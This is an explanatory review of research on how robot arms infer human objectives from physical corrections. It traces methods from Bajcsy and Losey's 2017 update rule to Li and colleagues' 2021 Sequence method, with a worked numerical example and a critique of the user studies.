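# Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections (Li, Canberk, Losey and Sadigh, 2021)

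## How Losey's earlier method learned from one correction at a time, 2017 to 2020

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that a person applies to a moving robot to change what it is doing. For example, a robot arm might carry a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table, holding it so high that it would break if it slipped, so a person nearby pushes the arm down. Researchers who work on physical corrections study how the arm should respond, especially after the person lets go.

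The most common answer is impedance control, which the engineer N. Hogan proposed in 1985. The controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and damper attached it to its planned path, so the motors pull harder the further the arm strays. The arm yields when a person pushes it, which keeps the person safe, but the plan doesn't change. When the person lets go, the arm rises to its old height, so they have to hold it down until the mug reaches the table. *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (Robohub, 2018), a plain-language account by the researchers who challenged this approach, traces the behaviour to the assumption that the robot's objective is correct. Under that assumption, any push is a disturbance, and the robot should return to its plan.

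In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) assumed the opposite, that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what it should do. The robot should lower the mug and keep it low for the rest of the task. Andrea Bajcsy of Berkeley and Dylan Losey, then a doctoral student at Rice University, contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Marcia O'Malley of Rice and Anca Dragan of Berkeley.

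### Trajectories, weights and a noisily rational person

A trajectory, written ξ, is the series of positions that a robot plans to pass through during a task. A feature is something measurable about a trajectory, such as its length or its height above the table, and Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for one trajectory. The weights θ are numbers that represent how much the person cares about each feature. The reward θ·Φ(ξ) is the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by its weight. The robot's planner searches for the trajectory with the highest reward under its current weights.

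In this model, the mug is too high because one of the robot's weights is wrong. The designer supplies the features in advance, and the person knows the right weights. The robot has to infer those weights from the person's pushes.

That requires a model of how people push. The 2017 paper assumes that the person is noisily rational, meaning they choose better options with exponentially higher probability but don't always choose the best. If one push leads to a reward one unit higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely under the model. A push that makes things worse is improbable but possible.

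The robot can't observe the weights θ directly, but it can treat each push as an observation of them, so in principle there is a mathematically best way for it to act. Nobody can compute this fast enough for an arm with seven joints, so Bajcsy and colleagues took three shortcuts. The robot plans as though it will know the true weights a moment later, so it never moves in order to provoke an informative push. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value. And it compares whole trajectories, because working out the long-run value of each force would take too long.

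In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a journal article that extends the early papers, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested how much the shortcuts worsen the robot's behaviour. They compared the fast calculation with a fuller one in a flat simulated world small enough to make the fuller one feasible. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with perfect behaviour. When the simulated person pushed as the model predicts, regret was 0.62 for the fast calculation and 0.55 for the fuller one. The difference is modest, though the test had only one unknown weight.

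### The 2017 rule, step by step

The first step turns a force into a trajectory. A sensor registers a push at one instant, but the person presumably wants more than one instant of the motion to change. The robot therefore bends its planned trajectory ξ_R in the direction of the push:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

Here U_H is a list containing the person's force at the current moment and zeros everywhere else, μ sets how far the trajectory bends, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. The researchers chose an A that ties each point to its neighbours, so the trajectory curves smoothly while its two ends stay fixed. If A treated each point separately, only the touched point would move. The technique comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017). The corrected trajectory is ξ_H, which the method then treats as what the person wanted.

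Next comes the score. The noisily rational person prefers corrected trajectories that earn a high reward and dislikes effort, so

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp( θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² )

The second term is a proxy for the person's effort, because changing the plan a lot takes a hard push. The constant λ represents how much the person minds that effort.

Over a task the robot receives many corrections, and it needs the probability of all of them together. This is where conditional independence enters. The method assumes that the joint probability is simply a product with one factor for each correction:

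P(ξ_H¹, …, ξ_Hᵗ | ξ_R¹, …, ξ_Rᵗ, θ) = P(ξ_H¹ | ξ_R¹, θ) × … × P(ξ_Hᵗ | ξ_Rᵗ, θ)

The assumption is that once the weights and the current plan are fixed, earlier pushes don't help predict the current one. The pushes can still be related, since they all depend on the same weights and each responds to a plan that earlier pushes have changed. But the assumption excludes a person who makes one push with the next already in mind, or who is correcting the effects of the last one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li et al., 2021) later dropped it for this reason.

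Each factor still needs a normaliser, the quantity that makes the probabilities add up to one. It matters because a correction is only informative by comparison with the others the person could have made. The exact normaliser is an integral over every possible trajectory, which is hopeless in real time. Bajcsy and colleagues used Laplace's method, which replaces the function under the integral with a bell curve around a chosen point, and they chose the robot's current trajectory ξ_R. The integral then has a simple answer and the likelihood becomes

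P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp( θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖² )

In effect, the formula now compares the corrected trajectory with one alternative, the robot's existing plan. This approximation is fast, but it is most accurate when that plan is optimal. The plan isn't optimal under the true weights, or the person would not be pushing, so the approximation is least accurate where the learning matters most.

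The last ingredient is a bell-shaped prior, centred on the starting weights, whose variance is α. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. The effort terms do not contain θ, so they make no difference to which θ is best, and they drop out. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best estimate equal to the starting weights plus α times the sum of all the feature changes so far. Since the old estimate already contains every term of that sum but the newest, the whole calculation collapses to

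θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Suppose the current plan scores 0.3 on closeness to the table, the corrected one scores 0.5, and α is 2. The weight on closeness goes up by 0.4. The robot replans with the new weights, and the arm stays low after the person lets go.

The update is this simple because the method treats pushes as independent. Otherwise, the robot would have to keep the whole history of pushes and weigh it against every other series of pushes the person might have made. Instead, it can discard each push after a subtraction and an addition, so replanning is the slow part. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) ran a method of this family on a real arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They wanted the loop to run 60 times a second, but the planner was too slow, and the robot ignored new forces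 until it had finished replanning.

The rule closely resembles two existing algorithms, online maximum margin planning and coactive learning, which had improved a robot's behaviour for the next attempt at a task. The 2017 paper derived the rule from a model of how people push the robot and used it during the current attempt.

Losey and colleagues simulated a robot that had to keep coffee away from a laptop, and compared learning weights from each correction with only adopting the bent trajectory. The robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person, because each bend fixed one stretch of the route. The learning robot replanned the rest of the route, and after four corrections it followed the desired path unaided. Learned weights also carry over within a task, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to a second.

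### The 2017 user study

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the method with ten people and a JACO2, a seven-jointed arm made by Kinova. The arm carried a cup and began each of three tasks with a wrong objective. In one it let the cup tilt, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Every participant did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with plain impedance control, where the arm gave way when pushed and then went back to its plan. The researchers could not observe participants' true weights, so they chose the objective themselves, showed participants the desired motion, and asked them to obtain it with as little pushing as possible.

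When the robot learned from corrections, participants applied less force than with impedance control (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time touching the arm (F(1,116) = 75.52), and the arm's motion was closer to the desired one (F(1,116) = 21.85). An F value compares the difference between two conditions with the variation within them. If the conditions were really the same, each of these three results would have had less than a one in ten thousand chance of occurring. On seven-point survey scales, participants rated the learning robot 5.10 for understanding what they wanted and 4.80 for collaboration, compared with 1.70 and 1.80 for impedance control.

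Participants found the learning robot's response about as easy to anticipate as impedance control's, rating them 4.70 and 4.90. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm would sometimes seem to "fall into another mode", which is a fair description of a robot that changes its weights and replans without any signal to the user.

The study is strong evidence that learning from pushes beats ignoring them. It is weaker evidence that this particular rule is the right way to learn, because the only method it was compared with could not learn at all. The participants all had technical backgrounds and came from the Berkeley community. More important for what followed, each task involved only the speed of the motion and one other feature, so the robot had a single weight to learn and a push was unlikely to teach it about the wrong feature.

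### Unintended corrections and one feature at a time

When the task has more features, a push can easily change one that the person did not mean to change. Someone who pushes a seven-jointed arm down towards the table will probably tilt the cup as well. The 2017 rule updates the weight of every feature that changed, so the robot learns that the person wants the cup both low and tilted. The person must then push again to undo the unintended update.

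The same four researchers proposed a remedy in 2018 in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. Real users do not give optimal corrections, according to the paper's abstract, which appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Their method therefore assumes that a person means to change one feature with each push. The robot finds the feature that changed most between ξ_R and ξ_H, updates that feature's weight by the usual rule, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

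Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight and replanning would shift the features, then pick the weight whose shift best matches the direction of the one the person produced. Computing those directions during a push takes too long, so the researchers assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that changed most. The features must be on a common scale for their changes to be comparable.

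Losey and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated people. The robot took into account the length of its path, the height of the cup and the distance to the person, and only the weight on height needed fixing. The two rules behaved identically when the simulated person pushed perfectly. When the person pushed noisily and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the all-at-once rule needed corrections during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-feature rule. The all-at-once rule needed more because the simulated person accidentally taught the robot to come closer, and then had to teach it to back off.

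Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In the harder task, where both the cup's angle and its height above the table were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with weights closer to the true ones. In the easier task, where only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule was better at leaving the angle alone but did significantly worse than the all-at-once rule on the height. This is plausibly because when a downward push happens to change the angle more than the height, the one-feature rule updates only the angle and ignores the push's effect on height.

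In both tasks, the one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction. It also learned better final weights when the arm's motion was wrong in several ways at once. However, it did not measurably reduce the force or time participants needed, and the arm's motions were about equally good overall with either rule.

In this study's survey, participants rated whether some of their corrections were "just meant to fix the effect of previous corrections". Such corrections depend on earlier ones, a link that conditional independence leaves out. The item belongs to a three-item scale about undoing, on which the one-feature rule did significantly better (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01). There is no separate figure for the item, and the scale compares two rules but doesn't measure how common such corrections are. Participants also knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their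 answers. The researchers treated these corrections as a symptom of the robot learning the wrong thing, and aimed to reduce them by having it learn less from each push.

Under both the all-at-once rule of 2017 and the one-feature rule of 2018, the robot learns from one correction at a time. It updates the weights after each push and discards that push before the next one arrives. "One feature at a time" refers to how many weights a single push may change, not how many pushes the robot interprets together.

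### Uncertainty, and corrections that nothing explains

Both rules also give the robot a single estimate without tracking how uncertain it is. If a person pushes the arm away from a laptop that stands near a table, the robot may learn to avoid the table too, even though the person was only correcting its distance from the laptop. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) replaced the fixed learning rate α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate together with its margin of error. The robot could then be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table. It could use this information during teaching, by choosing a starting position that would draw out a correction about the table, or afterwards, by avoiding the table as a precaution. In simulations, without human participants, the filter learned faster than the fixed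 rate, even when the simulated person corrected only the worst point on the path. The filter carries its uncertainty forward from one correction to the next, but it still treats the errors in successive corrections as unrelated.

Uncertainty about the weights doesn't help when the person cares about something that is not among the features. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot whose only feature is distance to the table, while a person keeps pushing to hold the cup upright. Those pushes also change the distance, so the 2017 rule keeps revising the weight on distance, and the arm oscillates. Their method measures how efficient each push was by comparing the force the person used with the smallest force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person used far more, they were probably trying to change something else, and the robot shrinks its update accordingly.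 When the robot is certain that its features explain the push, the formula reduces to the 2017 rule. In a study with 12 participants, the method gave lower regret when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001) and made no detectable difference when it was present. A similar method for full demonstrations could still go wrong when a missing feature was correlated with a known one. For example, some people who were keeping the cup away from their own body appeared to be avoiding the laptop. For corrections, the robot evaluates the efficiency of each push separately, and Bobu and colleagues left inputs that depend on one another over time to future work.

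## The 2021 method: judging a series of corrections together

Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag to a table and heading for a wet patch on the right. A person wants the bag on the left. Steering both arms at once is hard, so the person pushes one arm to the left while the other stays on course. This changes the distance between the arms, which squeezes or stretches the bag. A second push moves the other arm left and restores the bag's shape.

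Mengxi Li, Alper Canberk and Dorsa Sadigh, at Stanford, and Losey, by then at Virginia Tech, built their 2021 paper around this example. They argue that the two pushes only make sense together. The first push moves one arm to the left and squashes the bag, so a robot that learns from that push alone infers that the bag's shape doesn't matter much. But the person squashed the bag only because one push can't move both arms.

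Even a person with perfect control has to disturb the grocery bag's shape to redirect the arms. The unintended corrections in the 2018 work, by contrast, came from imprecise pushes, and a more careful person would make fewer of them. Updating one feature per push doesn't reliably solve the grocery bag problem, because the bag's shape may be the feature that changes most.

### Independent and Final

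Li and colleagues call their method Sequence and compare it with two others, Independent and Final. All three give each candidate set of weights a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule. They differ only in how they calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's corrections under a given set of weights.

Independent learns from each correction separately. Like the 2017 method, it multiplies together one factor per correction:

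P(ξ_Hⁱ | ξ_Rⁱ, θ) ∝ exp( R(ξ_Hⁱ, θ) − γ‖ξ_Hⁱ − ξ_Rⁱ‖² )

R is the reward θ·Φ, and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized, as λ did in the 2017 formula. The Independent method lets the robot learn during the task. It compares each push with the robot's plan at that moment. If every push fixes one problem without creating another, there is little reason to use a more complicated method.

Final ignores the individual pushes. It compares the trajectory that results from all K corrections with the plan the robot started with:

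P(ξ_Hᴷ | ξ_R⁰, θ) ∝ exp( R(ξ_Hᴷ, θ) − γ‖ξ_Hᴷ − ξ_R⁰‖² )

A side effect can't distort what Final learns if a later push completely repairs it. But the robot learns nothing until the task is over, and the final trajectory may still be flawed. Someone who can only move one arm at a time may end up with a path on which the robot keeps the right distance from an obstacle in some stretches and holds the bag properly in others, but doesn't do both throughout.

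The 2021 paper credits the idea behind Final to Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. In coactive learning, the person only has to show the robot a trajectory slightly better than the one it proposed, not the best one. Users looked at a planned motion in a simulator and improved it by picking a better one from a ranked list or by moving a point on the path. The robot added the resulting change in features to its weights. Jain and colleagues proved that average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds if each improvement closes, on average, some fixed fraction of the gap to the best trajectory.

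Final uses the comparison but not this learning rule. Its likelihood treats the final trajectory as a near-optimal choice, whereas the guarantee for coactive learning requires only that the trajectory be an improvement. Jain and colleagues also tested a version of maximum margin planning that treated every improved trajectory as optimal, and it ranked trajectories much less accurately than their own method. Final is therefore a reasonable test of how much the end result reveals, but a poor test of coactive learning.

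### Accumulated evidence

Sequence turns pushes into trajectories with the same bending formula as the 2017 method, except that each bend builds on the one before:

ξ_H¹ = ξ_R⁰ + μA⁻¹a_H¹

ξ_Hⁱ = ξ_Hⁱ⁻¹ + μA⁻¹a_Hⁱ, for i = 2, …, K

Here ξ_R⁰ is the robot's plan before anyone touched it, and a_Hⁱ is the i-th push. An earlier controller by Losey and O'Malley also let bends accumulate this way, but it changed the robot's path without learning the person's objective. In the grocery bag example, the trajectory ξ_H¹ squeezes the bag, and ξ_H² moves both arms to the left with the bag back in shape.

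The method then gives the whole series a score, which Li and colleagues call the accumulated evidence:

D = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_Hᵗ, θ) − γ Σ ‖a_Hᵗ‖²

Both sums run from the first correction to the K-th. The reward sum includes every trajectory along the way, because people won't crush their groceries even if that would let them finish in fewer pushes. The factor α^(K−t) makes older corrections count for less. This α is a decay rate, unrelated to the α in the 2017 rule. If α is 0.5 and the person has made three corrections, the three rewards are multiplied by 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They count equally if α is 1, and only the last one counts if α is 0, which makes the method almost the same as Final.

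Effort dropped out of the 2017 rule, but it matters in the 2021 method because the robot considers what else the person could have done. If the person could have pushed less and done just as well, as judged by some candidate weights, those weights become less likely.

Finally, the likelihood is proportional to exp(D). The person is still noisily rational, but chooses a whole series of corrections instead of a single push.

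### Comparing with the best possible series

The robot can't simply pick the weights with the highest D. Someone who cares a lot about the bag's shape would give nearly every series a low reward, so their weights would look bad whatever they did. The normaliser adjusts for this. The exact one is an integral over every possible series of K corrections, and Li and colleagues approximate it by its largest value:

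P(ξ_H¹, …, ξ_Hᴷ | ξ_R⁰, θ) ≈ exp(D) / exp(D*_K(θ))

D*_K(θ) is the highest accumulated evidence that a person with weights θ could reach with K corrections. The likelihood is 1 when the person's series is the best possible under θ, and it shrinks exponentially as the series falls further short.

*Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) had already used this kind of comparison to guess where a person was steering a remote-controlled robot arm. If the person's route is much worse than the best route to some goal, that is probably not their goal. Comparing with the best series under each candidate avoids the 2017 method's reliance on the robot's current plan, but the robot has to compute that best series.

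That is a hard search, because it involves both when to push and how to push. A task with 100 time steps has nearly four million ways to place four corrections. The paper's Algorithm 1 works on one candidate θ at a time:

1. Pick K correction times at random, skipping any combination it has already tried.
2. Keep those times fixed and use a gradient-based optimiser to find the pushes that give the highest D.
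3. If this D beats the best so far, store it along with its times and pushes.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds and return the best result.

The search uses only the starting plan, the candidate weights and the method's settings, which are all known before anyone touches the robot, so the researchers can run it offline and store the D* values. After each push, the robot bends the trajectory, computes D, looks up D* for each candidate, updates the probabilities and replans.

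The stored values apply only to one starting plan and a finite list of candidates. Four features with five possible values for each weight would give 625 candidates, and each would need a separate search for every K. The random search can also miss a candidate's best series, which makes D* too low and the candidate look more likely than it should. If the person finds a better series than the optimiser did, the likelihood exceeds 1.

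### A worked example

A small example, invented for illustration, shows how the three methods can disagree. Two arms start at positions x1 = x2 = 0, and their mean position m should reach 1. The reward is

R = −4|1 − m| − w|x1 − x2|

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises squeezing or stretching the bag. The person either cares about the bag's shape (w = 3) or doesn't (w = 0), and the robot initially gives the two cases equal probability. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 1. The person can make two pushes, each moving one arm by 0, 1 or 2. They push one arm by 1 and then the other arm by 1. The robot doesn't replan between pushes, and all three methods normalise by the best alternative.

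After the first push, the arms are at 1 and 0, so R is −2 − w. After the second, both are at 1 and R is 0. Each push subtracts 0.5 for effort, so the total score is −6 if w = 3 and −3 if w = 0.

Independent compares each push with the best single push available at the time. If w = 3, the best first move is to do nothing, which scores −4, while the actual push scores −5.5. If w = 0, the best first move is to push one arm by 2, which scores −2, while the actual push scores −2.5. The second push is the best available in both cases, so the likelihoods are e^−1.5 for w = 3 and e^−0.5 for w = 0. The robot concludes that the person probably doesn't care about the bag's shape.

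Final uses only the fact that both arms ended at 1. After subtracting effort, that is the best place to finish for either value of w, so Final learns nothing about w.

Sequence finds the best pair of pushes for each value of w. If w = 3, the best pair is what the person did. If w = 0, the best pair is to push one arm by 2 and then stop, which scores −2. The likelihood of the person's pushes is therefore 1 if w = 3 and e^−1 if w = 0, so the robot infers that the person probably does care.

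| Method | Actual and best score if w = 3 | Actual and best score if w = 0 | Probability that w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −6 and −4.5 | −3 and −2.5 | 0.27 |
| Final | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 | 0.50 |
| Sequence | −6 and −6 | −3 and −2 | 0.73 |

Independent and Sequence give the person's actual pushes the same scores, so their numerators are identical and only their normalisers differ. For w = 3, Independent compares the person's pushes with a best score of −4.5. No real pair of pushes can reach that score, because it combines doing nothing on the first move with a second move that repairs the damage from a first push.

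Sequence can still be wrong early on. After one push, the series contains only that push, so Sequence gives the same estimate as Independent, 0.27. The second push raises Sequence's estimate to 0.73, while Independent's stays at 0.27.

### How much depends on the alternatives

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options. For a physical correction, the options are all the single pushes the person could have made. For an improved trajectory like those in Jain and colleagues' work, the options are only the original and the improvement. In these terms, Li and colleagues made each option a whole series of pushes instead of a single push. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot doesn't observe option sets like this and may assume the wrong one.

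The result in the worked example depends heavily on which corrections the robot thinks the person could have made. Suppose the person isn't strong enough to move an arm by 2, and the robot knows it. Someone with w = 0 can then do no better than push each arm by 1. Sequence gives w = 3 a probability of 0.50, because the only evidence that the person cared about the bag was their decision not to make the bigger push. Now suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the person could have pushed both arms at once. Sequence then gives w = 3 a probability of only 0.05, because someone who cared about the bag would have had a strong reason to push both together. The search for D* therefore has to be limited to corrections that push one arm at a time, but the paper doesn't explain how its optimiser enforces this.

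Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated mistakes of this kind, using full demonstrations instead of corrections. In one test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at a goal. The robot assumed that they had also rejected a path that avoided a lava field but never reached the goal, so it inferred badly wrong weights. In the worst cases in the study, the robot learned the opposite of the true objective, though some kinds of wrong choice set did no harm on average.

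The approximation to the normaliser also affects the results. If the robot adds up all the options in the worked example, instead of taking only the best one, the probability that w = 3 becomes 0.83 under Sequence, 0.68 under Final and 0.65 under Independent. Sequence still does best, but Independent now correctly favours w = 3. If w = 0, the second push could just as well have gone to the same arm as the first, so the person's choice of the other arm is evidence that they care about the bag. If the robot takes only the best option, it ignores this evidence. Li and colleagues don't give the normaliser for Independent, but they describe it as following the same formalism as Sequence, so it probably used the same approximation.

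### Where conditional independence goes

The formula is closer to conditional independence than the paper suggests. D is a sum over corrections, so exp(D) is a product with one factor per correction. The corrections depend on one another only because each trajectory builds on the last, the decay depends on how many corrections came later, and the normaliser compares whole series. The worked example has no replanning or decay, so only the normaliser makes the corrections dependent. Adding decay can remove Sequence's advantage over Final. With α at 0.5 or below, both give 0.50. The paper doesn't report the value of α used in its experiments.

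The normaliser also implies a slightly odd model of the person. After two pushes, the robot scores them as though the person had planned exactly two from the start. If the person then pushes a third time, the robot scores all three as though the person had planned three from the start.

A more practical problem is that the likelihood ignores the robot's replanning between corrections. Suppose the robot responds to the first push by moving the other arm across on its own. If the person then makes a small adjustment, the formula adds it to ξ_H¹, a trajectory that the robot has already replaced and on which the arms are still too close together. Independent handles this better because it compares each correction with the current plan. Sequence could account for replanning, but its offline search would then have to simulate the robot's response to every series of pushes it considered, which would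 take much more computation.

Independent also differs from the system that Bajcsy and colleagues built in 2017. Their rule adds up feature changes, so the side effect of the first push would cancel out if the robot kept each bent trajectory as its new plan instead of replanning. In the worked example, the first push increases the gap between the arms by 1 and the second reduces it by 1, so the weight on the bag's shape ends up where it started. The 2017 likelihood, which uses the current plan as its normaliser, gives w = 3 a probability of 0.50 here, compared with 0.27 for Independent. If the robot replans, the second push starts from a different plan and the changes may no longer cancel. Comparing Sequence with Independent therefore tests the assumption that corrections are independent, but it doesn't show how Sequence would perform against the 2017 robot.

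## The 2021 experiments and what they measured

Li and colleagues compared Sequence, Independent and Final in two studies. Participants steered simulated robots in a web browser in one study and pushed two real robot arms carrying a bag of groceries in the other. Both studies measured how often each method identified the objective the researchers gave the participant.

### Giving people an objective

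Li and colleagues chose the participants' weights themselves, as Bajcsy and colleagues had done in 2017. They listed a few candidates and designated one as correct. They told participants which features had priority under those weights and showed them a trajectory that met those priorities. Participants were then told to make the robots behave as well as possible with as little physical effort as possible. This instruction fits all three methods, which model the person as trading reward against effort.

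*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* reports a measure called inference accuracy but doesn't explain how it was scored. Presumably a method got an episode (one run of the task) right when it gave the assigned weights a higher probability than any other candidate.

This design makes scoring possible but also makes the problem easier. The correct objective is always on the list, so a person never cares about something the robot has no feature for. Participants had also just watched the desired motion, and some may have copied it instead of weighing features against each other. People with vague preferences of their own would probably correct the robot less consistently.

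The researchers hypothesized that Sequence would be more accurate than Independent and converge faster on the assigned objective (H1). They also hypothesized that Sequence would be more accurate than Final in difficult tasks, where the person can't fully correct the robots, in addition to being able to learn during the task (H2).

### The web study

Fifteen people took part through a web browser. They watched the planned paths of simulated robots, modeled as moving points, and selected a robot and corrected it with the arrow keys. One scenario had a single robot and the other had a team of two. The researchers collected five episodes of corrections, apparently from each person in each scenario.

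The reward had four features: reaching the goal, keeping formation, avoiding a danger zone and travelling a short distance. Keeping formation meant the two robots stayed the same distance apart for the whole journey. In both scenarios the robots set off towards the wrong goal.

With one robot, Final was about as accurate as Sequence. People could correct a single robot almost perfectly, so the final trajectory contained nearly all the information the robot needed. With two robots, Final was much less accurate than Sequence. Li and colleagues explain that even someone who corrects the team as well as possible leaves a final trajectory that doesn't identify their objective.

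The reason is probably that the person corrects the robots at different times. Suppose a person redirects one robot at step 20 and the other at step 30. The robots are out of formation for ten steps, and the second correction comes too late to fix that. The finished trajectory then looks partly as if the person doesn't care about formation. Sequence can account for this because it compares the person's corrections with the best series of corrections available to someone who also has to move one robot at a time.

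Sequence was also more accurate than Independent in both scenarios. This is more surprising with one robot, since there is no formation to disturb. A push towards the right goal could still send the robot through the danger zone, so that the person needs a later push to fix the path, but the researchers don't discuss this possibility. If the gap is real, it is the paper's best evidence that corrections depend on one another outside two-robot tasks. The gap is hard to judge because the paper gives the web accuracies only in a chart and reports no significance test.

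### The grocery bag study

Nine people took part in person, using two Franka Emika Panda arms. The arms had no information that the bag was full and started carrying it towards a container on the right. Participants had to redirect it to a container on the left without squeezing or stretching it. The reward also included avoiding nearby objects, such as cabinets and a hat, and taking a short path. Each person provided five episodes of corrections, 45 in total. Each method had to choose among three candidate objectives.

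| Method | Reported accuracy | Episodes correct, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82.22 ± 21.99% | 37 |
| Final | 53.33 ± 13.30% | 24 |
| Independent | 31.11 ± 26.99% | 14 |
| Guessing among three | 33.33% | 15 on average |

The three methods almost certainly worked from the same recorded corrections, though the paper doesn't state this outright. There were only 45 episodes, and the reported accuracies of 82.22% and 31.11% correspond to 37 and 14 episodes out of 45. Neither would be a whole number of episodes out of 15, the number each method would have had if the episodes had been split evenly. Using the same corrections makes the comparison fairer than using different episodes for each method, because a participant's clumsy pushes affected all three.

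Independent did no better than guessing, even though it had several corrections to learn from in a typical episode. How striking this is depends on the three candidates, which the paper doesn't list. If one of them favored the container on the right, the corrections would have ruled it out almost at once, leaving a choice between the other two. Guessing between two gives 22 or 23 correct episodes. In that case Final, with 24, would have learned almost nothing about the bag, and Independent, with 14, would have been systematically misled. The worked example has the same pattern.

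The paper doesn't define its ± figures either, but they are close to standard deviations across the nine participants. The only scores that fit the figures for Sequence are all five episodes right for five participants, and four, three, three and two right for the others.

Li and colleagues report no significance test for these accuracies, but the ± figures allow a rough one. Even in the least favourable case, where Sequence did best with exactly the participants for whom the other method did worst, a paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.02 for Sequence against Independent and p ≈ 0.05 for Sequence against Final. The test is only approximate with nine people and scores from zero to five, but the gap with Independent is very unlikely to be luck, and the gap with Final probably isn't either.

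Nine people are too few to measure the gaps precisely. A 95% confidence interval for Sequence's average accuracy runs from about 64% to 100%. The researchers also don't report a power analysis, which is a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect reliably. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) observed in *Have I got the power?* that most papers at recent conferences on human-robot interaction didn't report one either.

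### One objective, and a task that suits the method

Every participant in the grocery bag study had the same objective, to keep the bag on the left and in good shape, and this is a bigger problem than the sample size. A method that always chose that candidate objective, whatever the person did, would have scored 100%. No participant was happy to squash the bag in any episode, so the study can't show whether Sequence would have detected that preference.

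Sequence overrates a candidate objective if its random search misses that candidate's best series of pushes. Someone who cares about the bag needs a well-coordinated series, which is harder to find than one that ignores the bag. Any such error is therefore more likely to favour the careful objective, and in this study that would have counted as a success. The web study provides some protection because the researchers say they varied the preferences across its scenarios, but they don't break down the results by preference.

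The task also guaranteed that corrections would interact, because in both studies participants could correct only one robot at a time and the reward penalised disturbing the spacing between the two. This is a reasonable test of whether Sequence handles the problem it was designed for. It doesn't show how often that problem comes up when a person corrects one arm doing ordinary housework, or how much Sequence would help there.

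It is also hard to tell how much the results depend on the methods' settings, because the paper gives no values for α, γ or μ and doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If they adjusted the settings after seeing these episodes, the reported accuracy is probably too high. The same value of γ could also make effort important in one method and almost irrelevant in another, because Sequence multiplies γ by the squared size of each push, while Independent and Final multiply it by the squared change in the trajectory.

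In *Learning to Adapt for Intelligent Robot Behavior*, a Stanford dissertation, Li (2023) reports both studies again with the same figures and adds a discussion of limitations that the conference paper lacks. Li acknowledges that the experiments used only a discrete set of candidates, and says that inference time grows in proportion to their number. Inference over the 625 candidates in the earlier example would therefore take about 200 times as long as over three. Li leaves continuous weights to future work, and also notes that most of the dissertation's work with people assumes fixed preferences. The 2021 studies couldn't test that assumption, because the researchers set the objective and kept it the same throughout an episode.

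### How the estimates changed as corrections arrived

For the grocery bag study, Li and colleagues plotted the probability of each candidate after each correction, because accuracy at the end of an episode doesn't show whether a robot could have used the estimate earlier. They showed both the average over participants and individual performance. They left out Final because it makes no estimate until the end.

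Under Sequence, the assigned objective stayed more probable than the other two as corrections came in. The researchers describe this as consistent across all participants, but it can't have been true of every episode, since Sequence got eight wrong. Under Independent, the assigned objective sometimes started with a high probability and then lost its lead, so the estimate got worse with more corrections.

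According to the paper, Independent infers from the first push that the bag's shape doesn't matter. This would explain a bad start better than a good start followed by a decline. The decline makes more sense if people alternated between the arms in small steps, disturbing the bag repeatedly.

Suppose the target in the worked example is 2 instead of 1, and the person makes four pushes of 1, alternating between the arms. Independent's probability that the person cares about the bag is 0.38 after two pushes and 0.18 after four, because the third push separates the arms again. Sequence gives 0.50 after four pushes. It avoids Independent's error but can't identify the objective, because a person with either objective would have done better with fewer, larger pushes. Sequence's advantage may therefore depend on how closely people's pushes resemble the efficient series it assumes.

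The plots are also the only evidence about H1's claim of faster convergence. The paper concludes that its results support both hypotheses, but it doesn't state how many corrections either method needed. Since Independent was wrong in 31 of 45 episodes, it often didn't converge on the assigned objective at all. The evidence for higher accuracy is much stronger than the evidence for faster convergence.

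### Accuracy without effort, time or opinions

The 2021 paper compares what three methods inferred from people's corrections. Unlike the 2017 study by Bajcsy and colleagues, it reports no measure of participants' effort, time or opinions, or of how well the arms moved.

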